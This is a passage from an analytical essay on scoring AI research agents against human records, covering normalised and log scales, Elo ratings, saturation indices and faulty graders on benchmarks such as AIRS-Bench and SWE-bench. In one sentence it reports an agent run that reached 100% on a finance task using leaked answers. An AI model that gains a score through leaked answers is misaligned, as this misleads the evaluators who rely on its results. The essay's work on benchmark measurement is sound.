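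Reliability matters much more for the one-shot agents. One-shot gpt-oss-120b scored 0.161, against 0.402 for the same model with the greedy scaffold, but their averages per valid run are about the same. This suggests that the scaffold's search helped mostly by getting a working program submitted. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the one-shot agent's few valid runs may have come mainly from easy tasks, which would raise its average.

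Reliability alone doesn't produce good research. CWM with ReAct had the highest valid submission rate, at 91%, but came fifth on normalised score. Lupidi and colleagues suggest agents that take risks may do better.

Counting a failure as 0 is defensible, since an agent that delivers nothing has contributed nothing. But an agent that often crashes can then have the same average score as one that always submits mediocre work.

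*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) reports sub-task completion and improvement over the baselines separately. Its five tasks are built from 2025 conference papers, with each paper's own method removed. An agent running GPT-5 completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average, and it improved on the supplied baselines in only one of 15 runs.

ResearchGym's quality measure has its own weakness, though, because it divides the agent's score by the record without subtracting a zero point. On the SICK example, the agent's accuracy of 0.80 would score 0.88, and random guessing would score 0.37. The agent's accuracy leaves a gap of 12% by this measure, 26% on the linear scale and 45% on the log scale.

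### Scores near the ceiling

A perfect result has no remaining error, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the normalised score becomes infinite. This has happened on AIRS-Bench's FinQA task, a set of questions about financial reports, where one of Hambardzumyan and colleagues' four runs scored 100% using leaked answers. The four runs averaged 0.671, below the record of 0.780, but their average normalised score is infinite.

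The scale also magnifies small differences between near-perfect results. SVAMP has 300 test questions and a record of 0.942. If the worst score is set at 0, an agent that goes from 150 wrong answers to 149 gains about 0.002 in normalised score, while one that goes from two wrong answers to one gains about 0.24, about a hundred times as much. If the answer key is wrong on one of those last questions, a large part of the agent's score depends on a labelling error.

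The formula also assumes the ceiling is reachable. Suppose errors in the SICK answer key limit any honest method to 0.94, and the worst run is again 0.50. With 0.94 as the ceiling, the best agent run's normalised score rises from 1.19 to 1.54, while the score of the agent at 0.80 falls from 0.55 to 0.45. A linear scale avoids this problem because its formula doesn't include the ceiling.

*MLS-Bench* (2026) avoids infinite scores by placing the human reference at 0.5 and a perfect result at 1. For a metric with a known limit, it first calculates what fraction of the distance from a fixed floor to the limit the agent has covered. It then raises this fraction to the power that puts the reference at 0.5. In the SICK example with a floor of 0.50, the power is about 3.3, so the agent at 0.80 gets 0.19 and the one at 0.931 gets 0.61. As on the log scale, a point of accuracy adds more to the score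 near the limit than lower down, but a flawless run scores only 1, so it can't dominate the average. Capping the logarithm would also keep the scores finite.

### Whether a log scale is the right choice

The main argument for a log scale is that progress gets harder as results approach the ceiling. Lupidi and colleagues call their formula the "march of 9s" transform, after a phrase the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularised for the effort of making systems more reliable. They want moves from 0.9 to 0.99 and from 0.99 to 0.999 to count equally, since each removes nine-tenths of the remaining error. On a linear scale, the second move would count for a tenth as much as the first and would barely change the score on a benchmark whose records are already high.

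Users also often care about ratios of errors. Someone who checks a model's answers by hand has half as many mistakes to correct when accuracy rises from 0.98 to 0.99. A rise from 0.50 to 0.51 leaves them only 2% fewer, although the two gains are equal on a linear scale.

The strongest argument against a linear scale that starts from the worst run comes from tasks with unlimited errors, where it gives absurd results. The web-traffic forecast with an error of about 470 billion would get a linear score of about 0.998. Its log score of 0.188 is too generous, but still low enough to show that the forecast is poor. One terrible run can stretch the linear scale so much that nearly every other valid run scores close to the record. This is probably why the five molecular tasks take the top five places in the paper's linear ranking, ahead of both SICK tasks, which come first on the log scale.

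The first objection to a log scale is that it assumes gains get harder near a perfect score, which nobody has tested on these tasks. In the SICK example, going from 0.905 to 0.931 counts as much as going from 0.50 to 0.64. But the human record came from a single language model, RoBERTa, further trained on the SICK data. The agent did the same with RoBERTa and a newer model, DeBERTa, and combined their predictions. The last few points may be among the easiest to gain once a better pretrained model is available to download.

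On other tasks, early progress may be the hard part. The human record on APPS, a set of programming problems, is only 0.187, and most agents solved almost nothing. The log and linear scales nearly agree there because the record is so far from a perfect score. With a worst score of 0, an agent that solved 10% of the problems would get 0.51 on the log scale and 0.53 on the linear one. Neither scale gives extra credit for the first few problems, however hard they are to solve.

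A log score is also harder to interpret. A linear score of 0.74 means that the agent has covered 74% of the points between the worst run and the record, which anyone can check against the raw results. A log score of 0.55 means that it has covered 55% of the halvings, but most readers would not understand "55% of the way to the human record" that way. The log scale also lowers every score that falls short of the record, so it favours the conclusion that the benchmark still has plenty of room, which is usually what its designers would like to find.

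The log scale seems the better choice for error measures with no upper limit, provided the zero point is the score of a simple method rather than of the worst run. For accuracy the choice is less clear, and the easiest solution is to publish both scales, as Lupidi and colleagues do in their appendix.

### What the average hides

An agent that matched the record on eight tasks and scored 0 on the other 12 would average 0.40, the same as an agent that scored 0.40 on every task and closed the gap on none of them.

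The actual agents were somewhere in between. The greedy agents averaged 0.67 on the five easiest tasks and 0.03 on the five hardest. The five hardest tasks account for over a third of their total gap. A low score on a hard task isn't always a sign of poor research ability. On SVAMP, for example, the average was 0.01, but the human record came from prompting GPT-4, a much stronger model than any the agents had in local storage.

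Averaging over runs and agents also hides tasks on which an agent has already beaten the record. At least one run beat the record on four tasks, including Winogrande and Rideshare, but those two averaged only 0.19 and 0.20 over all agents and are in the "hard" group.

Scores above 1 can hide failures in the same way. An agent that scored 1.3 on ten tasks and 0.7 on the other ten would average exactly 1, which looks like parity with the human record even though the agent trailed it on half the tasks.

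## What an Elo gap to the human record says

The average normalised score doesn't show how many tasks an agent won. Lupidi and colleagues also gave each AIRS-Bench agent an Elo rating, a score from competitive chess that depends only on wins, losses and draws. It doesn't require a ceiling, a zero point or a choice between a linear and a log scale. An agent with more than twice the record's error on the free-energy task loses to the record, however badly the worst run did.

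The human record has an Elo rating of 1674, and the best agent, o3-mini with the greedy scaffold, has 1146. Lupidi and colleagues conclude from this gap that the benchmark is "very far from saturated". We can infer from the 528-point difference that the agent rarely beat the record, but almost nothing about how close it came when it lost.

### How wins become ratings

Each task is a game between every pair of agents, and the better score wins. If two agents get the same score, or neither submits a valid answer, the game is a tie. The human record enters as one more player. With 14 agents and the record there are 105 pairs, so 20 tasks give 2,100 games if each pair meets once per task. (The description of the method leaves open whether an agent's score is its average over runs or whether individual runs meet separately.)

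The Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from paired contests, assigns each player a skill θ. The chance that player a beats player b depends only on the difference between their skills:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(θ_b − θ_a)).

Two players of equal skill each have a 50% chance of winning. A computer then finds the skills that make the observed results most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side. At the best fit, each player's expected number of wins across all its games equals its actual number.

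The last step converts the skills to the familiar chess scale:

R_a = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × (θ_a − average θ of all players).

The average player therefore has a rating of exactly 1000. Putting the two formulas together gives

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a) / 400)),

so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and 800 points means 100 to 1.

The best agent on AIRS-Bench is 528 Elo points below the human record, which puts the odds in the record's favour at 10^(528/400), or about 20.9 to 1. At those odds, the record wins about 95% of comparisons. If an agent and the record were the only two players, the gap would be 400 × log10(record's wins / agent's wins).

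| Tasks the agent wins out of 20 | Odds in the record's favour | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | no limit |
| 1 | 19 to 1 | 512 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 382 |
| 3 | 5.7 to 1 | 301 |
| 4 | 4 to 1 | 241 |
| 5 | 3 to 1 | 191 |
| 6 | 2.3 to 1 | 147 |
| 8 | 1.5 to 1 | 70 |
| 10 | even | 0 |
| 12 | 1 to 1.5 | agent leads by 70 |

The steps are uneven. A second win closes the gap by 130 points, while the tenth closes it by only 35.

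The table also helps reconcile the Elo gap with the headline result that agents beat the record on four tasks. Four wins would correspond to a gap of 241 points, less than half the published one. But the four wins come from the best runs of three different agents, chosen after the fact, whereas the Elo gap describes one agent's typical results. o3-mini, the highest-rated agent, produced none of the four winning runs.

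Applied to all 14 published ratings as a rough check, the formula implies that the record should lose about 2.0% of its comparisons with agents. About 1.6% of results actually beat it, so the ratings seem to describe the record's wins and losses fairly well.

### How often, and not by how much

Two hypothetical agents, one steady and one erratic, show what the rating leaves out. Suppose that on every task the worst run has an error of 0.50 and the record has an error of 0.095, as in the SICK example. The steady agent's error is 1% larger than the record's on all 20 tasks, so its accuracy is 0.904, compared with 0.905 for the record. The erratic agent makes no valid submission on ten tasks, and its error is 1% smaller than the record's on the other ten.

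| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks won against the record | 0 | 10 |
| Elo gap, with only the record as opponent | no limit | 0 |
| Average normalised score | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Most people would rather use the steady agent, and the normalised score ranks it higher. On Elo, however, it is infinitely far behind the human record, while the agent that fails half the time is level with the record.

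The real ratings contain a milder case. Devstral with the greedy scaffold and GPT-4o with ReAct have almost the same normalised scores, 0.179 and 0.178, but their Elo ratings are 908 and 978. A 70-point lead means GPT-4o should win about 60% of their comparisons. The likely reason is that Devstral delivered a valid answer in only half its runs, compared with about 80% for GPT-4o, but scored higher when it did. Those higher scores raise Devstral's average, but Elo counts a win the same regardless of its margin.

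A failed run and a near miss each count as one loss against the human record. If an agent becomes more reliable but the runs that would have failed still don't beat the record, its direct results against the record stay the same. The added reliability then helps only by improving the agent's results against other agents.

### The other players affect the gap

Those results matter because the model estimates all the skills together. The steady and erratic agents also play each other, and each wins ten tasks. Fitting all three players together puts the erratic agent 131 points behind the record instead of level with it, and shrinks the steady agent's unlimited gap to 263 points. The erratic agent drew with an opponent that always loses to the record, so the fit lowers its estimated skill. The steady agent's estimate rises because it drew with an opponent that is level with the record in direct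 play.

Adding an identical copy of the steady agent widens the erratic agent's gap from 131 to 218 points, even though the erratic agent still has the same ten wins against the record. Testing several close variants of one agent can therefore change the measured distance between a different agent and people.

This happens because the results don't fit a single ranking of skill. The record beats the steady agent every time, but both only draw with the erratic agent. If the results did fit a single ranking, adding players would change the gap much less. Results on research tasks probably often don't fit one, since an agent can be good at language tasks and poor at molecular ones.

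The absolute ratings are even more sensitive, because the formula holds the average at 1000. If Lupidi and colleagues added several very weak agents, the record's rating would rise above 1674 without any change in human research. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which ranks language models by their play in games, ties new ratings to the average of a fixed set of older models so that the reference level stays the same when new models are added, although their results can still change the gaps.

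### Ties and players who never lose

Double failures mainly affect the weakest agents, and they can't occur in games with the record, which always has a score. One-shot Devstral failed in about 94% of its runs and one-shot CWM in about 88%. If those failures were spread evenly over the tasks, both agents would fail in about 83% of their games against each other. Each double failure counts as a tie, which pulls their ratings together. The two ratings ended up only 30 points apart, at 738 and 768.

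A player that never loses causes a more serious problem, which statisticians call complete separation. If the record wins all 20 games against a single agent, a gap of 1,000 points fits the results better than 500, and 2,000 fits better still, so no finite gap fits best.

A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for extreme skill estimates. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), which rates chat models, subtracts 0.01 times the sum of the squared skills from the quantity it maximises. If the human record beats one agent 20–0, this penalty gives a gap of about 1,013 points, and a penalty ten times as strong gives about 680. Neither number measures how far the agent is behind the record, because the results show only that the agent never won.

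Penalties affect ratings most when few games are played. *SocialGym* (2026), a set of social games for language models, fits one rating for each game and one for all the competitive games together. The single-game ratings rest on only 54 to 90 episodes per model and stay closer to the starting value of 1000 than the combined ratings do. A small gap on a small benchmark may therefore be due more to the penalty than to how close the players are in skill.

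### Twenty tasks are a small sample

The published AIRS-Bench ratings are medians from a bootstrap. Lupidi and colleagues randomly sampled the results with replacement 100 times, refitted the ratings each time, and took the range covering the middle 95% of the fitted ratings. Each end of that range therefore depends on only the two or three most extreme fits.

The small number of tasks is a bigger limitation. If an agent beat the record on one task of 20, the direct estimate of the gap would be 512 points. If the bootstrap resampled whole tasks, about 36% of the samples would omit the winning task, making the gap in those samples infinite. At the favourable end of the 95% interval, the winning task would appear three times and the gap would be about 301 points. The interval would therefore run from 301 points to infinity.

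Including the other agents narrows the interval because their results also provide information about the agent's skill. But the 2,100 games aren't independent. An easy task tends to be easy for many agents, so resampling individual games would make the interval too narrow. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* checks for a related problem by also resampling linked games as groups. The Chatbot Arena leaderboard, whose general approach Lupidi and colleagues followed, now calculates its intervals with a formula, according to LMArena's *Arena-Rank*. This saves computing time but doesn't remove the uncertainty from having only 20 tasks.

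### The record is a fixed number

Unlike in chess, where both players' performance varies from game to game, only the agents' performance varies on AIRS-Bench, because the human record is the same published number in every game.

This can widen the gap a lot. Suppose a research group trained its model three times and published the best result, that results vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, and that an agent's runs average one point below the published result. The agent then beats the record in about 16% of its runs, which is a gap of 290 Elo points. If someone reran the human method for every game, it would average about 0.85 points below the published result, and the agent would win about 46% of the time. The gap would fall to about 30 Elo points even though the agent had not changed.

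The record also combines results from many groups, so no single person or team has a rating of 1674. A researcher who spent one day on each of the 20 tasks would presumably also fall short of the record on most of them, and could easily have a rating closer to the agents' than to the record's.

### Counting the size of a win

An obvious way to improve Elo is to make large wins count for more. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) does this for research agents that try to make a small language model's training program more efficient. There are nine targets, such as fewer parameters, less memory or shorter training time, and the model must stay above a minimum quality. An agent can run up to 100 experiments per target, each with at most ten minutes of training.

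Their ratings start at 1500 and change after every comparison, as in traditional chess Elo:

change in rating = 32 × m × (result − expected result).

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the expected result is the win probability from the current ratings. The multiplier m depends on the ratio between the two scores:

m = min(3, log2(1 + margin / typical margin)), with margin = log(loser's value / winner's value).

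The typical margin is the median over all pairs on that target. A win by that margin has a multiplier of 1, and a win by seven times that margin reaches the cap of 3. Ties leave the ratings unchanged. Because the order of games affects the final ratings, Chen, Ge and colleagues averaged them over 4,000 random orders.

With Claude Opus 5 as the model, the scaffold GEAR reduced the parameter count to 13.20 million. AutoScientists reached 13.91 million, and TPE, a conventional program that only tunes preset options, reached 26.35 million. By this formula, GEAR's win over AutoScientists has a multiplier of about 0.4 and its win over TPE about 2.4, so the larger win counts almost six times as much. This keeps some of the information that plain Elo discards. However, a rating gap now predicts a share of wins in which big wins have extra weight, not the simple share of games won, so the conversion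 table above doesn't apply.

TPE lost all 54 of its comparisons, another case of complete separation. A Bradley–Terry fit without a penalty would put it infinitely far behind. Here its rating is 1039, 311 points below the next method. The gap is finite because a finite number of updates can move a rating only a limited distance. Its size depends on the update size of 32 and the number of targets, as well as on how badly TPE performed.

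The ratings also depend heavily on the choice of opponents. Each language model has its own pool of scaffolds, with an average rating of 1500. GEAR is rated 1622 with Opus 5 and 1835 with GPT-6 Astra, a difference of 213 points. Yet its raw results with GPT-6 Astra were better on five targets and worse on four, which would amount to a lead of about 39 points if the two versions were compared directly. Most of the difference comes from the opponents, and Chen and colleagues rightly compare ratings only within a pool.

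Auto-Research Arena can't measure the gap between agents and human experts, because the starting program has no rating and no human expert attempted the nine targets. Its claim of "substantial headroom" is about scaffolds. A simple method that tries one change at a time came second with both models, ahead of several elaborate methods. This suggests that scaffolds can still be improved, but it doesn't show by how much.

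### Fixing the human level at 1,000

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures AI agents against human professionals, though not on machine-learning research. It contains 240 freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis, each with the work a paid professional delivered. Human evaluators judged whether a client would accept the agent's version as at least equal to the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

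Evaluators also compared agents' work with each other, and these comparisons are used to calculate the Elo ratings. The automation rate is the chance that an agent wins or ties against the professional, so it connects the agents' ratings to a human one. Mazeika and colleagues then shifted the scale to put the human baseline at 1,000. An agent's rating therefore shows how far its work is from human work, and adding weak agents can't raise the human rating. Under the same convention, the AIRS-Bench human record would be rated 1,000 and the best agent 472.

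The best agent in 2025, Manus, had a rating of 509. Its gap to the human rating can't be compared with o3-mini's slightly larger gap on AIRS-Bench, because Manus was rated against a single professional's work on each project and o3-mini against the best published result.

The anchor doesn't guarantee an accurate gap, either. Manus's 491-point gap implies that it matches or beats the professional about 5.6% of the time, but its automation rate was 2.5%, which corresponds to a gap of about 636 points. The lowest-rated agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, shows the same mismatch, with an implied rate of about 3.3% and an automation rate of 0.8%. A penalty on extreme ratings might explain this, since it would pull the agents' ratings towards the human level.

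Elo was still useful for comparing the agents. The automation rates of the best and worst differed by about four projects out of 240, too few to rank the agents with confidence. Direct comparisons could also detect progress on projects that no agent finished. The ChatGPT agent had a lower automation rate than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.3% against 2.1%) but a slightly higher Elo rating. However, evaluators were less consistent in direct comparisons, agreeing 56.9% of the time on which of two agents had done better, with ties allowed, compared with 94.4% on whether work was acceptable.

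By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had raised the best automation rate to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Converted directly to Elo, this is a gap of about 291 points, down from 636. If the 240 projects are a random sample, the 95% interval for the gap is about 230 to 350 points. The newer agents also had better scaffolds and larger budgets, so the model alone didn't narrow the gap. The leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, ranks agents by automation rate rather than Elo, which seems sensible now that the rates are far enough from zero to separate the leaders.

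The July update also shows that an evaluation can rank models correctly and still give the wrong distance between them and people. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge in place of human evaluators, the judge put the models in nearly the right order but passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people had passed 6.25%. In Elo terms, that would have cut the gap to the professionals from about 470 points to about 265.

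A small tournament can understate the gap even with human judges. In *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025), agents proposed solutions to problems taken from machine-learning papers, and human judges compared the proposals with each other and with the original abstracts. The human abstracts won 17 comparisons and lost one, but their rating of 1187 was only 68 points above the best agent's. A 17–1 result between two players would normally imply a gap of 492 points. The ratings most likely stayed close because they started level and had too few games to spread out. With updates of the size used in Auto-Research Arena, a player with 17 wins and one loss against opponents who stayed at the starting rating would gain only about 170 to 190 points.

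### Choosing between Elo and the normalised score

Elo is better for ranking agents when tasks have very different metrics or errors without an upper limit, provided every agent has attempted the same tasks. But it measures the distance to a human record poorly when agents seldom beat that record, because the direct evidence depends on a few wins and the rest comes from other agents' results. The number of tasks won is easier to understand for this purpose and doesn't depend on which other agents took part. It should be reported with the share of runs that won.

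The normalised score is better for showing how close an agent came, as long as its zero point and ceiling make sense. They don't on the AIRS-Bench tasks with enormous worst errors, where a recorded loss is more trustworthy than a normalised score of 0.97.

On AIRS-Bench, the tested agents were well behind the record by both Elo and normalised score. The two measures differ mainly in which agent ranks first, and the gaps between the top agents are too small to matter. By Elo, o3-mini is first, 24 points ahead of gpt-oss-120b, which is enough to win about 53% of comparisons. By normalised score, gpt-oss-120b is first and o3-mini is third, 0.011 behind.

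A larger disagreement between the two measures would help explain how the agent falls short of the record. A high normalised score with a large Elo gap means the agent loses narrowly on almost every task, so a small improvement could turn many losses into wins. The steady agent, for example, would go from losing all 20 tasks to winning all 20 if it cut its error by 2%. A low normalised score with a small Elo gap suggests the agent beats the record on some tasks and fails badly on others. The next step would be to find out whether those failures are crashes that a better scaffold could fix or problems the agent can't solve.

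## When a benchmark can no longer rank the best agents

AIRS-Bench couldn't reliably rank its best agents, even though all of them were well short of the human record. A benchmark loses resolution in this way when the differences between the leading agents are smaller than the errors in measuring them.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues express this loss of resolution as a number between 0 and 1, which they call the saturation index. It compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the measurement error in that gap. For a model that gets a share s of n test items right, they put the error at

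SE(s) = √(s(1 − s) / √n).

The usual formula divides by n rather than √n. They chose √n because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest ones would otherwise have shown almost no error. The index is then

S = exp(−R²), with R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²),

where s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores. An S near 1 means that the top five are within measurement error of one another, and an S near 0 means that they are clearly apart.

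Here are two invented leaderboards, each with 400 test items and a human record of 65%.

| | Leaderboard X | Leaderboard Y |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent | 52% | 95% |
| Fifth-best agent | 50% | 70% |
| Error in the gap between them | 15.8 points | 11.3 points |
| R | 0.13 | 2.20 |
| S | 0.98 | 0.008 |

Every agent on leaderboard X is at least 13 points short of the human record, but the benchmark can't rank the top five. Leaderboard Y still separates the top five, even though all of them have passed the human record.

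The index is better for comparing benchmarks than for judging one alone. With the usual formula, leaderboard X would have an index of 0.73 instead of 0.98. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the usual formula for real benchmarks, the order hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five.

They calculated the index for 60 text-only benchmarks of language models and found that 29 had an index of 0.7 or higher, including 14 at 0.9 or higher. These counts include benchmarks that no model has come close to solving, because the index measures only how close the top models' scores are to each other. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%, while the maths benchmark Math-500 has an index of 0.92 with its top five models between 98.2% and 99.2%. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability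 and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the index by type of task and found that most writing benchmarks were highly saturated well below the maximum score. He attributes this to the ambiguity of the tasks, which would make the highest achievable score lower than the nominal maximum.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. The share with an index of at least 0.7 was 42.9% among those under two years old and 54.5% among those over five, a difference too small to be statistically significant on its own. In a regression on all the factors, age and the number of test items had the most consistent effects. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because more items mean a smaller error, which the formula turns into a lower index for the same gap. Keeping the test answers private made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so.

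### Ties among the leaders

In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) studied the same problem in agents by re-scoring released runs of eight benchmarks. Most agent benchmarks record only whether a run passed or failed. Dong and colleagues argue that a single pass or fail carries too little information to detect small differences and gives no credit for doing better than the human or expert reference.

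The first problem is clearest on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported bugs and requested changes in open-source Python software. An agent completes a task if its change to the code (its "patch") passes hidden tests. The benchmark covers software engineering rather than research, but its leaderboard is one of the easiest to check because the maintainers publish every agent's result on every task.

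Dong and colleagues sort agents into tiers, which are groups of agents that the benchmark can't distinguish. They go down the ranking from the top and start a new tier only when an agent is significantly worse than the current tier's leader. Because the leader is the highest scorer in its tier, it has probably been a little lucky, so an ordinary test would find too many false differences. To correct for this, they shuffle the agents' names within each task many times, which simulates agents of equal ability. In each shuffle, they record the largest difference between any two agents, relative to its error. An observed difference counts only if it exceeds nearly all of these. They then repeat the test on the remaining pairs. In simulations with ten equal agents, this method produced a false split 3–6% of the time, compared with 11–24% for a common alternative.

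In September 2024, the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers. Two years later, the top ten spanned 3.6 points and formed a single tier, although a second tier appeared in 59% of random resamples of the tasks. The test can usually detect a difference of about 6.3 points, but the largest gap between consecutively ranked agents was 1.4 points. The top ten also formed a single tier on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which consists of command-line tasks, and two tiers on OSWorld-Verified, which tests desktop computer use.

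Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, explain why the ties are so hard to break. The top ten agents in their snapshot of SWE-bench Verified all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, leaving 164 that could distinguish any of them. For a given pair, only the tasks that one agent solved and the other didn't are informative. If one agent alone solved b tasks and the other alone solved c, the difference is significant when roughly

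|b − c| ≥ 1.96 √(b + c).

Two agents that disagree on 54 tasks would need a lead of at least 15 tasks for the difference to be statistically significant. If the split is 28 to 26, the benchmark would have to be about 52 times as large (1.96² × 54 / 2²), or about 26,000 tasks, to make the lead significant. Liu and colleagues estimate the same number for a typical pair of neighbouring agents at the top of the ranking. If the agents split their disagreements in a 60:40 ratio, about 900 tasks would be enough, so adding tasks that expose real differences helps far more than adding tasks like the existing ones. Deleting the tasks that every agent solves did not make any neighbouring pair distinguishable, although it more than doubled the spread of the top 30 scores, from 8.8 to 18.7 points.

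By the same reasoning, if two agents never tied on AIRS-Bench's 20 tasks, one would have to win 15 of them before a simple count of wins showed a significant difference. The sizes of the wins provide more information, but they vary between runs, and *AIRA_2* used only three or four runs on many tasks.

Luck also inflates the top score. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated that the leading score on SWE-bench Verified, 79.2%, was about 0.9 points too high. They repeatedly drew 268 of the 500 tasks at random (with repeats), compared the winner's score on each draw with its score on the full set, and adjusted for the smaller sample. Seven of the record's 13 rises in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. The inflation also makes the remaining headroom look slightly smaller than it is. It shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks, so cutting it to 0.3 points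 would take about 4,500 tasks.

Tiers reflect the evidence more accurately than ranks, but their size depends on the rule used to form them. On SWE-bench Verified, the top tier contained 23 agents by Dong and colleagues' test, 13 by Xu and colleagues' method, and either 8 or 19 by Liu and colleagues', depending on whether they corrected for making many comparisons. The leaderboard snapshots differ a little, but the rules probably account for most of the variation. Being in the top tier means that the benchmark hasn't shown an agent to be worse than the leader, not that the two are equally good.

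### Errors in the grading

Adding more tasks to a benchmark wouldn't fix a faulty grader. SWE-bench Verified grades patches with hidden tests that the software's original developers wrote to check one particular fix. In one task, the patched code has to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The tests use only text passwords, so 25 patches that would fail on a numeric password still passed.

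*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write stronger tests. It first added tests for code that the original tests never ran, then generated plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch any that still passed. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones (about 20%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. Stronger tests can also be wrong. On 53 of the 500 tasks, Yu and colleagues had to correct the first version of the new tests because it required details specific to the official fix.

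Dong and colleagues used these tests to compare the size of the grading errors with the gaps between agents. The tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches, and the rate ranged from 10.8% to 23.2% across agents. After allowing for chance, the rate still varied by about 2 points, while agents next to each other in the ranking are typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. An agent could therefore outrank its neighbour because the benchmark's weak tests missed more of its mistakes.

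Dong and colleagues' control experiment suggests that the corrected ranking shouldn't be treated as the true one. The correction reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that weren't exactly tied, but deleting the same share of passes at random also reversed about eight. The fall from first place to fifth is therefore weak evidence about which agent is better. The stronger tests did help identify the top tier, which they cut from 23 agents to five.

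Graders also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, had flawed tests or descriptions. Some tests required a function name that the task never mentioned. If nobody could pass these tasks honestly, the highest possible honest score on the benchmark would be about 84%, and most of the apparent headroom would not exist. But Dong and colleagues' top ten agents between them passed 91% of the benchmark's tasks, so agents do pass some of the flawed ones. Contamination may partly explain this, since the models OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their official fixes from memory.

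OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Yu and colleagues had already found that stronger tests lowered scores on SWE-Bench Pro by about as much as on SWE-bench Verified, so grading was no more reliable on the harder tasks.

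### Scores that stop at the human reference

Pass/fail scoring has a second problem when agents overtake the reference. *ALE-Bench* (2025) consists of 40 past contests from AtCoder, a Japanese programming site, where people competed to find the best solutions they could to problems such as planning a route. The contests lasted from about four hours to two weeks, and entrants could keep submitting better solutions.

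ALE-Bench normally scores agents by their average contest performance, which separates the top ten into three tiers. Dong and colleagues re-scored the same runs as pass or fail, where a pass meant reaching the level of the median human. Five models then passed 39 of the 40 problems, and the top ten formed a single tier, with a saturation index of 1.00. (Their version of the index compares models task by task, so its values aren't directly comparable with Akhtar and colleagues'.) Giving partial credit for results below the median human still left the top ten in one tier. The information that had separated them was all in how far their runs exceeded the median human, a level that 47.8% of runs had beaten.

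Raising the bar can separate the best agents, but it makes weaker ones harder to tell apart, because any single bar distinguishes only agents whose ability is close to it. Dong and colleagues tested this by dividing the models into 46 released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later. Setting the bar at the contest winner's score split the top ten later models into two tiers, but 89% of the earlier models then scored zero on every problem. The top ten later models fell back into one tier when the bar was chosen to separate the earlier models. Dong and colleagues had to estimate many of the release dates, but the later models whose dates they could verify showed the same pattern.

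### A score with room above the reference

They propose a graded score instead. Let J be the quantity a task measures, such as speed, J_base the result of a simple baseline and J_ref the human or expert reference. The score shouldn't depend on the unit of measurement, so it can depend only on the ratio x = J / J_base. They also require that improvements add up: doubling a program's speed and then tripling it should earn as much in total as making it six times as fast in one step. In symbols, f(xy) = f(x) + f(y), and the only continuous functions that satisfy this are f(x) = k log x. Setting the reference's score to 1 gives k = 1 / log(J_ref / J_base). With a lower and an upper limit, the score for a valid run is

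s = min(3, max(0, log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base))).

An invalid run scores 0. Suppose the task is to speed up a program and an expert doubled its speed.

| Agent's result | Pass/fail | Credit up to the reference | Clipped log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| half the original speed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.41 times as fast | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 times | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 times | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 times | 1 | 1 | 3 |
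| 16 times | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The floor at 0 keeps one disastrous run from dragging down the average. The clip at 3 keeps one very high score from dominating it, which could happen when the reference barely beats the baseline. One expert solution in SWE-fficiency, a benchmark about speeding up real software, made the program only 1.001 times as fast. An agent that doubled the speed there would score 693 without the clip. The value 3 is a convention, but it seems to matter little. The clip affected 4% of ALE-Bench runs, and lowering it to 2 or removing it did not change the number of tiers among the later models.

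The baseline and reference are "dated anchors", which means the designers fix both and record the date. This keeps scores from different years on one scale. On AIRS-Bench's log scale, by contrast, a new worst run can move the zero point. Running times depend on the machine, so the anchor programs must be rerun on the agent's hardware. Anchors can also connect an old version of a benchmark to a new one. When Dong and colleagues split ALE-Bench into an easier and a harder half, rerunning three agents linked the two scales almost as accurately as rerunning every old model.

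The weakest step in the derivation is the rule that improvements add up, which is a value judgment. A user who needs a program to finish within a second may care about the first doubling of speed but not the third. The new score's ranking agreed with the models' human contest ratings only about as well as the pass/fail ranking did, but the new score has the advantage of separating agents that pass/fail leaves tied.

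### Where the graded score doesn't help

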